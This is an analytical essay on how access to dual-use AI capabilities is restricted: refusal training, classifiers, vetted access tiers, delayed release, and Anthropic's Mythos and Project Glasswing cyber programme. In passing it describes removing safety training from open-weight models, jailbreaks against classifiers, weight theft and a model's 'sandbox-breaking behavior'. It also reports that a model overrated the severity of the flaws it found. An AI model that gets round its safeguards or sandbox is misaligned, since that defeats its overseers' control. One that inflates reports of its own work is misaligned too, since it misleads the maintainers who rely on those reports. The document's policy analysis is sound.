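# Restricting AI Capabilities for Safety: Exclusion, Dependency and Who Decides Access

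## How access to AI capabilities is restricted

A hospital's security team and an attacker may both want an AI system that can find weak points in the hospital's network, the team to fix them and the attacker to break in. Whoever decides which of them may use it often has little to go on except the wording of their requests, which can be identical. AI companies now make such decisions routinely, and governments have started to make some of them. The same problem arises in biology, where advice that speeds up work on a gene therapy can also help someone develop a dangerous virus, and with systems that write persuasive text or fabricate video.

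A *capability restriction* is any measure that keeps some people from using an AI capability that others may use. The *gatekeeper* is whoever can grant, refuse or withdraw access. Most disputes about restriction concern *frontier models*, general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. What a model can do depends on its weights (or parameters), the numbers set during training. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and answer requests over the internet, or publish them. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter.

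A *dual-use capability* can be used for attack as well as for protection or research. The standard example is writing exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of a software flaw. In tests by Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, its Mythos model took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A hospital can run that exploit on its own machines to learn which ones to repair first, but a criminal can also use it to attack the hospital.

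### The forms of restriction, from mild to blunt

The mildest restriction is for the developer to train the model to refuse certain requests. Everyone gets the same model. This refusal behavior is encoded in the weights, so anyone who has them can remove it with further training. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model, for less than $200 of computing. People without the weights can still try a *jailbreak*, a way of phrasing or staging a request so that it gets past the safeguards.

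A classifier is a separate AI system that monitors the exchange and intervenes when it detects a risky topic. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a two-stage version in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A probe that takes little compute checks the model's internal activity on every request, and a second model assesses whatever the probe flags. The developer can adjust a classifier without retraining the main model, which affects how long a restriction lasts. Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards two months after releasing the model, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer diverted biology requests in testing. This implies that Anthropic was willing to let Fable answer most of the biology requests that had previously been diverted, including questions about lab results and symptoms.

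Vetted access turns from what someone asks to who is asking. The gatekeeper checks users and lifts some safeguards for those it approves. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

- Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and checking whether a flaw is real. Individuals can apply as well as organisations.
- Red Team Access covers authorised break-in testing and exploit development, for organisations only, with up to 75 approved users each.
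- Specialized Access covers attack testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, with up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews these applications together with the US government.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed among its considerations the legal environment an applicant works in, the chance that someone could compel it to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. An honest applicant can be refused on any of these grounds. Axios reports that OpenAI runs a similar scheme for its own cyber-capable models.

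Developers can restrict access to a model by delaying its release to nearly everyone. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the first Mythos model to a small group of defenders through a programme named Project Glasswing. It set no date for general release, which would wait until the company had safeguards it trusted. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built good enough safeguards. The general release came in June.

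Developers can also remove hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. This is blunter than vetting because a gatekeeper can't later give the hospital access to knowledge the model doesn't have. It counts as a capability restriction only if the developer keeps another version that has the knowledge. Users may also get around the removal by pasting the missing material into a request. A related method limits how much training improves certain skills. For the models it released in November 2026, Anthropic kept some skills that could speed up AI development roughly at the level of an earlier model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

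Most other restrictions depend on keeping a model's weights private. A developer that hosts its model can monitor use, slow it down, cut off abusers, update the safeguards or shut the model off. Toh and Jain point out that it loses all of these powers over any copy that someone has downloaded. They also list what everyone else loses when weights are private: the ability to run a model locally and privately, adaptation to neglected languages, reproducible research, and less reliance on a few suppliers. Private weights can still be stolen. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 acknowledges that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching the model's unsafeguarded biological capabilities, for instance by stealing the weights. A competitor can also copy part of a model's ability by training another model on its answers, which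 developers call *distillation*.

Export controls are the bluntest way to restrict access, because governments sort people by nationality, location or destination, with little regard for what they want to do. The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 and lifted them the same month.

### One model, two levels of access

Anthropic combined several of these measures when it launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two models have the same weights. Fable 5 was for the general public and had extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and frontier AI development. Mythos 5 had some of the safeguards lifted and was available only to approved users.

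Suppose the hospital's team learns that its patient-records server has a known flaw and asks Fable 5 for a working exploit to confirm that the server is vulnerable.

1. A classifier checks the request. Anthropic designed the cyber classifier to cover exploitation and offensive tasks in a broad sense, so a request for an exploit falls squarely within its range, whoever sends it.
2. The classifier prevents Fable 5 from responding.
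3. In the web, desktop and mobile apps, the request passes automatically to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and a notice tells the user about the switch. Programmers who reach Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface get a block by default, with a category of reason attached, and can choose to set up the same hand-over.
4. Opus 4.8 handles the request with its lesser skill and under its own safeguards. The team may get a useful answer, a partial one or a refusal.

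When an approved Mythos 5 user sends the same request, no cyber classifier diverts it, and the full model works on the exploit. The outcome differs only because of the user's account. Approval also lifts only some of the safeguards. The cyber partners had the cyber safeguards lifted, while the biology researchers Anthropic planned to admit would have the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted but keep the cyber ones. The two versions are probably better understood as one model with safeguards that can be lifted separately than as two products.

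Anthropic reported that outside testers found no universal jailbreak of the classifier, meaning one method that works across many requests, in more than 1,000 hours of paid searching. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made progress towards one in a brief testing window. Anthropic says that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is likely impossible, and it aims to make them slow and difficult enough to catch. That is a reasonable aim, but it means the classifier delays attackers without ruling out a successful attack.

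The effect on the hospital is harder to estimate from the published figures. Anthropic said that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no diversion, but that figure covers all users, including people who draft letters and analyse spreadsheets. A security team asks about security all day, so a far higher share of its sessions could be diverted. At launch, the team also had no ordinary way around the classifier, since Mythos 5 was available only to existing Glasswing partners.

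Both have since eased. Anthropic released the current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 ahead of potential IPO*. They again share one model. Blocked cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8, and blocked biology requests now go to Opus 5. In early testing, Anthropic counted about 60% fewer cyber blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

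The hospital can now apply for Defense Access, which covers checking whether a flaw is real. It has to verify itself as an organisation, describe its security work and attest to certain controls on its accounts. Anthropic aims to answer within two days. If the hospital wants to build its own attack tools, it needs the Red Team tier. Companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can also use Mythos 5.2 without joining the verification programme, through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws. They benefit from the model's skill at finding flaws but can't direct it freely. This might cover most of what many hospitals need.

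### Four meanings of access

People who argue about "access" to AI often mean different things by it. They may mean using a model, studying or testing it, building on its weights, or having a say in its governance.

A hospital with Defense Access can use the model but do little else with it. It can't inspect or alter the weights. It also can't freely extend that use to others, because the programme covers work on the hospital's own systems, and serving customers requires separate approval. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that would let outside customers prompt the model themselves.

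An outside tester may see more of what a model can do than almost any customer, and still have no right to use it for ordinary work or to stop its release. The UK AI Security Institute, the testing organisation METR and the company Frontier Design examined the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. For the June models, Anthropic says it engages outside evaluators to test different versions, which can include one without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Toh and Jain treat access for auditors as a separate class that cuts across their tiers. This seems right, because whether a university may examine a model for flaws should not depend on whether it would also be a safe customer.

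Access to a model's weights is the strongest form of technical access. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can use, study and change it, and the developer can't take that copy back. But the downloader has no say in what the developer trains next or whether it publishes those weights. Many companies and researchers that depend on open-weight models are in this position.

An organisation can have a say in governance without having any of the other three. A standards body, for example, could set the rules for who gets access to a model without using the model itself. Toh and Jain propose a similar arrangement. In Anthropic's programme, the US government helps review applicants for Specialized Access. A power company in another country has no comparable role in writing the criteria, even if it is approved for that tier.

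Offering one kind of access does not satisfy a demand for another. If a government asks for a role in deciding how a model is released, giving its ministries customer accounts does not meet that request. A cheaper subscription does not help a researcher who needs to alter a model's weights.

### Exclusion that safety rules do not cause

Many people who can't use a frontier model have never been blocked by a safety rule. One way to tell whether a rule is what excludes someone is to ask whether they could use the capability without it. Switching off every safety classifier would not give access to a clinic that lacks reliable electricity or an internet connection.

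Price is the most visible of these other barriers. Both 5.2 models cost $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). A hospital that can pay for Fable 5.2 can therefore also pay for Mythos 5.2, and only the safety rule restricts its access to Mythos. A hospital too poor to pay these prices can use neither model.

A shortage of computing power can also restrict access. At the June launch, Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions for two weeks, then charge extra for it until it had enough capacity to include it again. Under that plan, limited capacity could have cut off some subscribers even though the safety rules hadn't changed. Open weights don't remove this limit, because people still need the hardware to run a large model.

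Language also excludes people, but less visibly. Anthropic notes that the quality of Claude's output varies by language, so two nurses with the same kind of account can get answers of different quality if they write in different languages.

The categories can overlap. To get Red Team Access, an in-house team must show proof of a security programme, such as a current security certificate or a bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It also needs background checks and tightly controlled devices. Each requirement has a plausible safety purpose, since anyone who takes over an approved account gains all of its access. Meeting each one also takes money and staff time. A large hospital group may already meet them all. A small hospital with two technicians could fail because it can't afford to, and the safety rule would then be part of the reason it is excluded.

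## The argument for restricting dangerous capabilities

A safety rule that keeps a hospital from a tool it could use to protect itself needs a strong justification. The usual one draws on work about AI misuse, about when scientists should publish dangerous findings, and about military strategy. It has five premises:

1. Some AI capabilities, once anyone can use them, raise the chance of very large harm.
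2. Nobody can take back a model's weights after publishing them.
3. Defences against the new harm take time to build.
4. Restricting the capability delays its spread, and defenders can use the delay to prepare.
5. The delay costs less than the harm it averts.

If all five are true of a capability, whoever controls it should restrict it until the defences are ready. Critics mostly doubt that restriction makes enough difference, or lasts long enough, to outweigh its drawbacks. They rarely deny that people will misuse AI.

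### How much danger a model adds

Much of what a model can tell an attacker is already on the internet, so a dangerous answer doesn't by itself make the world more dangerous. The relevant measure is *marginal risk*, the risk a capability adds to what people could already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a six-step framework for assessing marginal risk in open-weight models. An assessor names a threat and the people who might carry it out, then works out what risk and what defences exist without the model. The assessor next looks for evidence that the model adds to the risk, asks how easily new defences could counter any added risk, and sets out the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They note that the studies may still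 be right, but on their own the studies don't show that open models increase the risk.

The same test can give different results for different misuses. In a preliminary analysis, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They judged the added risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because a customised model lets someone with no photo-editing skill produce them. The judgement about software flaws dates from February 2024 and assumes that better models won't dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. That assumption looks much weaker given how quickly Mythos can write exploits.

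The objection narrows the premise to some capabilities but does not refute it. It also depends on what a model is compared with. A new model may add a lot compared with a web search but almost nothing compared with a rival's model from last month, and the next developer can then excuse its own release in the same way. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, think researchers deciding whether to publish should not reason this way, but should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This seems right for a government that can bind every developer, but it is less convincing for a single company whose rivals will release anyway, because its restriction may burden its own users without making anyone safer.

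The added risk also depends on who the attackers are. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps people who can apply a finding but could not discover it themselves. A state intelligence agency may not need the help, and a complete novice may be unable to use it. A finished tool is more dangerous than a research paper in this respect because less skilled people can use it.

### Why published weights are different

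A developer that withholds a model can still publish it later, but can't withdraw it once it is published. Testing the model before release offers only limited protection. Toh and Jain point out that people can retrain a published model, merge it with others or build it into an autonomous agent, and the developer's tests covered none of those versions.

Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that the problem starts before a model is published. Ordinary training leaves many copies of a model on many chips, and no known method lets one government prove to another that it has deleted them all. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a few are enough to run it. A government therefore has to watch far more machines to control the use of a dangerous model than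 to control its training.

Delay does irreversible harm too, for example when a patient dies before researchers find a treatment. Irreversibility alone therefore can't settle whether to restrict a capability. It is a reason to wait when somebody expects to learn or build something in the meantime.

Barnett goes further and recommends that governments act early, because nobody can tell in advance where the point of no return lies. Taken alone, this argument would support restricting almost any model at almost any time. It is more plausible for measures that impose little burden and only keep a later restriction possible, which *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls "building the brakes". Both works are about slowing AI development, but the distinction also applies to access, because maintaining the ability to restrict a model imposes much less of a burden than restricting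 it.

Irreversibility is a much better reason to keep weights private than to refuse a hospital an account, because a developer can close an account but can't recall weights it has released. Hosted access still carries some irreversible risk, since an attack can happen before the developer notices the abuse, but each abuser has to get past the developer's monitoring first.

### How fast defenders can fix a flaw

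Whether a dual-use capability does more harm than good depends partly on the *offence-defence balance*, the relative ease of attacking and defending (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019, *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*). One measure is how much an attacker must spend, compared with the defender, to reach a given level of success. Shevlane and Dafoe apply the idea to knowledge and ask whether a finding is more useful to attackers or defenders.

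Shevlane and Dafoe argue that whether publishing a flaw helps attackers or defenders depends largely on how easily the flaw can be fixed. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to its customers automatically, so disclosure usually helps defenders, at least once the company has had time to act. Other flaws are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. Biologists still have no vaccine for HIV. Criminals have used an AI imitation of a chief executive's voice to trick a company into sending them money, exploiting the fact that people recognise one another by voice, which no one can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will help attackers on balance more often than publishing software flaws does.

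Defenders can still hope that better tools will favour them in the end. Garfinkel and Dafoe give a simple model in which this happens. Suppose a system has N unknown flaws. An attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The expected number that the attacker can still use is

S = A × (N − D) / N

Suppose a system has 10 flaws, and an attacker and a defender have equally good tools for finding them. If each finds one flaw, the attacker can expect to have 0.9 usable flaws. If each finds five, the number rises to 2.5. If each finds nine, it falls back to 0.9, and if each finds all ten, it is zero. Better tools help the attacker at first, because the two sides tend to find different flaws, but later help the defender, because few flaws remain that only the attacker knows about.

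The model assumes that a defender who finds a flaw also repairs it in time. Many hospitals can't, because they have to wait for a supplier or can't switch off a machine that patients need. A small extension, which is not in Garfinkel and Dafoe's paper, shows how much this matters. Let the defender repair only a share p of the flaws it finds, and let the attacker use the rest:

S = A × (N − pD) / N

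If defenders repair half of the flaws they find (p = 0.5), the attacker can expect 3.75 usable flaws when each side finds five, 4.95 when each finds nine, and 5 when each finds all ten. The number never falls as both sides find more. In this version, better tools start to favour the defence only if defenders repair more than half of what they find. An organisation that is slow to repair flaws may therefore gain little from access to a flaw-finding model alone, and extra time or technicians might help it more.

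### Using the delay to adapt

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, use *adaptation* for changes in society that reduce the harm from a capability without changing the capability or who has it. They sort these changes by the point at which they intervene. Take an attack on a power grid or a hospital network:

- Avoidance makes the attack less likely, for instance through international agreements that help police catch the attackers.
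- Defence makes it less likely to succeed, for instance through AI systems that detect intrusions.
- Remedy limits the damage afterwards, for instance through spare capacity, fast repair and compensation.

Most defenses against misuse take months or years to put in place, and a restriction can provide some of that time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the period between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its general availability an *adaptation buffer*. During this period, people can see what attackers will soon be able to do and prepare for it. Her suggestions include helping infrastructure operators rework their security, building the newest models' skills into widely used defensive software, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. She presents these as a sketch and says she isn't an expert in cybersecurity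 or biosecurity.

Toner calls the period a buffer because it is temporary. Although the best models keep getting more expensive to build, the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. Bernardi and colleagues give the early example of GPT-3, which took at least $4.6 million of computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. To prevent anyone from obtaining a given capability, a government would have to monitor smaller and smaller developers, and eventually perhaps individuals. Toner therefore rejects indefinite restriction as a way of preventing misuse but supports limited measures that lengthen the buffer.

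Sayash Kapoor and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan are more sceptical of restriction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They put the gap between frontier models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. A government that tries to restrict capabilities for longer, they argue, will need ever more intrusive powers, such as licences for model releases and limits on open weights. And if a society relies mainly on restriction, a breakthrough that makes training cheaper could suddenly leave it exposed. They favour building resilience instead, for example through bug bounties for schools and hospitals.

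This is a strong objection to relying on restriction alone. But Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limiting access might help in the short run, and that early testing could give defenders more time. They also concede that the US government has a poor record of investing in resilience. That record weakens the case for delay, which helps little if nobody prepares, but it weakens their own proposal just as much, because building resilience without a delay requires the government to be just as competent and to work faster. The two sides are closer than they sound, and they mainly disagree about whether a few extra months would change what defenders get done.

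A few months may be plenty for software that updates itself, but is unlikely to be enough for thousands of hospitals to replace old equipment. Toner admits that some buffers may be too short to prevent serious attacks.

The argument therefore supports delaying access to a capability until a defence against it is ready. Whoever imposes the delay should be able to name the defence, the people building it, and the evidence that would show it is ready. If no one is building the defence, the delay only postpones the harm. The reason for the restriction lapses once the defence is ready. It also lapses if attackers get the capability some other way, since the restriction then mainly affects honest users.

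By this standard, the first Mythos release was only a partial success. Anthropic put defenders first, in line with the argument, but its condition for ending the release concerned its own safeguards and could be met while most hospitals were still unprepared.

### Weighing the harm against the cost

Removing a model's knowledge of virology might hinder a bioterrorist, but as Bernardi and colleagues note, it may also hinder students and scientists who work on disease. The literature on misuse contains much less about the extent of this harm. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't count what society loses when a developer keeps a model closed, and Shevlane and Dafoe leave out the benefits of publication unrelated to security. An assessor therefore couldn't decide whether to restrict a capability using either framework alone.

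The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a new model can write exploits for hospital equipment, and hospitals need twelve months to upgrade their defences whether or not anyone restricts the model. If everyone gets the model today, attacks will do $100 million of damage a month until the upgrade is finished, compared with $70 million without the model. The marginal risk is the $30 million difference, which disappears after the upgrade. Restricting the model keeps it from attackers, but it also costs honest users $20 million a month in security work and research they can't do.

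Each of the first twelve months of delay removes a month in which attackers have the model and hospitals aren't ready. Further delay averts no more harm, but honest users continue to lose the model's benefits. The table shows the harm averted minus the benefit lost, in millions of dollars, for three levels of marginal risk.

| Length of delay | $10m added harm a month | $30m added harm a month | $60m added harm a month |
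| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | −60 | +60 | +240 |
| 12 months | −120 | +120 | +480 |
| 18 months | −240 | 0 | +360 |
| 24 months | −360 | −120 | +240 |

If the added harm is $10 million a month, no delay is worthwhile. At $30 million, the best delay is twelve months, and a restriction that lasts longer than eighteen does more harm than good. At $60 million, the restriction could last three years before its total losses outweighed its benefits, but each month after the first twelve would still reduce the net benefit.

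The verdict also depends on assumptions that the table holds fixed. In the middle column, with a twelve-month delay, the restriction prevents no harm and costs $240 million if hospitals put off their upgrade until the model comes out. If thieves steal the weights after six months, the restriction prevents $180 million of harm but still costs $240 million, because honest users remain locked out. The result is the same if hospitals need the model for the upgrade itself, which takes eighteen months without it.

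For catastrophes, the marginal risk is usually a guess. An added harm of $30 million a month could stand for a one-in-a-thousand monthly chance of a disaster that costs $30 billion. If the chance is really one in three thousand, the added harm is $10 million, which reverses the decision about whether to restrict. It is hard to see what evidence could distinguish those two probabilities for a disaster that has never happened. Someone who cares more about avoiding the worst outcome than about the average might restrict in either case. That attitude to risk is defensible, but it is a choice about values that better testing of the model won't settle.

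### What would justify a permanent restriction

Defences against some capabilities may never arrive. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. If an AI capability is similarly useless to defenders, waiting for a defence achieves nothing, and the choice is between restricting the capability permanently and accepting the danger.

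The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the extreme case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far, humanity has drawn mostly beneficial balls and some mixed ones, but the urn might contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In one of his thought experiments, anyone can make a nuclear weapon from easily available materials, and no city is safe because a few people among billions would use one. His hypothesis is that technological progress will eventually produce such a capability, making devastation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone condemns, the world can't reliably solve its most serious coordination problems, and people have widely varying motives. Bostrom doesn't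 claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

If an AI capability were a black ball, it would make no sense to lift the restriction after two years. But a permanent restriction would require much more than keeping one company's model behind a login. Toner asks what would happen if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could start with large enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The resources needed for a given AI capability do shrink in this way. Bostrom considers constant surveillance of everyone as a possible response, and acknowledges that a government could abuse it terribly. A permanent restriction enforced this way could therefore create a danger comparable to the one it prevents.

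A case for restricting a dangerous capability would have to show at least that the harm is catastrophic, that no achievable defence would reduce it enough, and that the restriction can be enforced without powers that are themselves a catastrophic risk. The third is probably the hardest to show when people can reproduce the capability on cheap hardware.

Narrow refusals are much easier to justify. Hardly anyone has a legitimate need for step-by-step instructions for releasing a pathogen in a city. If people lose almost no benefit each month from a refusal, it can stay in place indefinitely and still be worthwhile, even if it stops only some attackers. The same reasoning doesn't justify restricting a model's general skill in virology or in finding software flaws, which many people need for their work.

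### Who is inside, and who decides

The calculation so far treats everyone outside the developer alike, but gatekeepers can admit some users during a delay, which can change whether the delay is worthwhile. With an added harm of $10 million a month, a six-month delay averts $60 million of harm and costs $120 million in lost benefit, so it isn't worth imposing. If the gatekeeper admits the users who account for three quarters of that lost benefit, and no attacker gets in with them, the cost falls to $30 million and the delay becomes worthwhile. But each added account is another that an attacker could take over, so at some point admitting more users starts to undo the delay. The premises don't determine where that point is, or whether a small hospital should get access before a large security company that protects many hospitals.

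The five premises don't determine who should make the decision either. Whoever estimates the marginal risk, the progress of the defences and the harm to those left out may gain from a particular answer. A company can sell access to the restricted version. A government may want the capability for its own intelligence services, or want to keep it from a rival. A developer, a national regulator and an international body could accept all five premises and still draw up very different lists of who gets access.

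## Cybersecurity: which defenders get the tools

In cybersecurity, one such list already has a public record. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only about fifty organisations access to Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model. Seven months of figures now show how many flaws the model found and how few have been fixed. Both figures are relevant to whether more defenders should have had access.

### What Mythos can do, and what attackers have done

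The UK AI Security Institute tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks where a model has to carry out a multi-step attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's ranges, according to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). This is strong evidence that the model can link the steps of an attack together, but weaker evidence that it could successfully attack a well-run company's network, because a simulation can't fully reproduce the people and software that watch for intruders.

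There is little sign so far that attackers are exploiting flaws found with AI. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws, but almost none of them get*, reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck traced 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery for the first half of 2026. He found confirmed attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is about the same rate as for flaws in general. Only one confirmed attack involved a flaw found through Anthropic's programme.

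These numbers are less reassuring than they look because they cover only published flaws, and people usually publish a flaw to get it fixed. If an attacker finds one with AI and keeps quiet about it, it won't be counted until a victim notices. Attackers have also become faster. Half of the flaws they exploit now have a confirmed attack within 80 days of disclosure, compared with 120 days a year earlier. The change may have little to do with AI, but it still gives a hospital less time to install a fix.

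### Project Glasswing

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because it had no safeguards it trusted and expected that releasing the model without them would make it much easier for almost anyone to attack flawed software. It set up Project Glasswing so that some defenders could start fixing flaws before other companies built equally capable models.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software (code anyone can read and reuse). More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the programme and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

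In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It had worked on the expansion with the US government, among others, and required each new organisation to meet its security requirements. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. That is a sensible criterion for a small programme, since one repair in widely used software protects everyone who runs it. But an ordinary hospital will almost never meet it, however exposed it is, and must depend on its suppliers being included.

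After the first month, Anthropic said that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two grades. Cloudflare, which carries and protects a large amount of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them in those grades. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had already found 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*).

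Outsiders can't check the total of 10,000, because the partners keep most flaws secret until users have had time to update. In April, VulnCheck searched the public catalogue of known flaws and found 75 entries that mentioned Anthropic, 40 that credited its researchers, and only one that explicitly credited Glasswing. The programme was about a week old, so this doesn't prove much. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2026) denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding software flaws.

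Other critics cited Anthropic's own test results. In a test of exploiting Firefox, Mythos ran its own code in 72.4% of attempts, but in fewer than 5% once the testers removed the two most exploitable bugs. The test also used an imitation of the browser that lacked some of its protections.

These objections weaken the claims about exploiting flaws more than the claims about finding them. Mozilla's 271 flaws are probably the best evidence for the programme, since Mozilla's own engineers had to fix every one and had no reason to repair flaws that weren't there. The count doesn't show how much of the tenfold increase came from the model, because Mozilla had more practice by then and may have searched harder.

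### Repair is slower than discovery

Anthropic also uses its models to scan open-source projects, separately from the partners' work on their own code. Each suspected flaw starts as a *candidate*. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce it, judges its severity and writes a report for the project's maintainers, who are often volunteers. The maintainers then write a fix, or *patch*, and everyone who uses the software has to install it. Some maintainers ask for the raw findings instead, and Anthropic sends those without the outside check.

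Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of this process. On 2 November it stood as follows:

| Stage | Findings | Share of candidates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates | 37,966 | 100% |
| Reviewed by an outside firm | 6,376 | 16.8% |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 15.8% |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 | 13.4% |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 9.6% |
| Patched | 629 | 1.7% |

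The best-known version of these figures dates from September, when Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined the ledger in which Anthropic records its disclosures. Of 26,153 findings, about 10% had reached a maintainer, and the ledger listed only 202, or 0.8%, as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches at the time, or 1.6%. Garrity couldn't reconcile the two numbers, but either one supports his main point that very few of the findings had led to a repair. His company sells vulnerability data, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

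The percentages make the programme look somewhat worse than it is. The 37,966 candidates include minor flaws, duplicates and mistakes, and maintainers can't patch flaws nobody has told them about. Of the flaws Anthropic had reported by November, maintainers had patched about 12%. Many of the reports were recent, and a project may fix a flaw without announcing it.

The gap between candidates and patches is growing, which is more worrying than its current size. Between Garrity's count and 2 November, the models added 11,813 candidates while the dashboard's patch count rose by 208, or about 57 new candidates for each new patch. In May, Anthropic reported that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

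Part of the problem is that the model overrates the severity of its findings. In Garrity's sample, Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while the maintainers who received them gave those ratings to only 51.3%. When Mythos reported five flaws in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, its lead developer Daniel Stenberg accepted one as a real vulnerability. Garrity therefore doubts Anthropic's claim at the time that 91.4% of reviewed findings were valid. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because Anthropic counts a finding as valid if the bug is real, even if somebody has already reported it or the maintainer doesn't intend to fix it. Volunteer maintainers with limited time care more about whether the bug needs fixing.

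If Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of flaw-finding is extended to defenders who repair only some of the flaws they find, it favours the defence only when they repair more than half. Open-source maintainers have so far repaired much less than that, though the share should rise as older reports get fixed. The dashboard also counts a flaw as patched before users have installed the fix. Anthropic holds tens of thousands of suspected flaws that nobody has fixed, which would be useful to an attacker who stole them.

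I think money for maintainers would have helped volunteer projects more than a longer partner list, but access was the main problem for organisations that can repair their own code. The same tool seems to be much more useful when its user can also change the software. Mozilla fixed its 271 flaws within one release. Companies using Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks with a weaker public model. Anthropic attributed this largely to the companies fixing code they owned.

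### The argument for letting more defenders in

Supporters of broad access argue that attackers will get these capabilities whatever Anthropic does. Defenders are too numerous and scattered for any partner list to cover, and some of those left out maintain software that everyone depends on. Excluding them would then leave vulnerabilities in that software open without keeping the capabilities from attackers.

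Much depends on how soon attackers catch up. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. Some evidence also suggests that people without Mythos can find the same flaws. Garrity found 18 cases in which a project had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. In a separate test, all eight open-source models tried, including a small one that was very cheap to run, identified one of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. That test is weak evidence at best, because identifying a flaw that somebody has already located is easier than searching a large body of code without knowing whether it contains any.

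This evidence weakens both the case for restricting Mythos and the case against it. If cheap public models can find the same vulnerabilities, restricting Mythos does little to stop attackers, but a hospital without it also loses little, because it can use the cheap models too. Exclusion does serious damage only when the restricted model is much better than the public ones and some attackers have an equally good model anyway. Those attackers could well be state intelligence services, which may build or steal such models. They are less likely to be ordinary criminals, at least for the first months. The premise that attackers will catch up is therefore a stronger argument for giving early access to likely targets of states, such as power companies, than for giving it to everyone.

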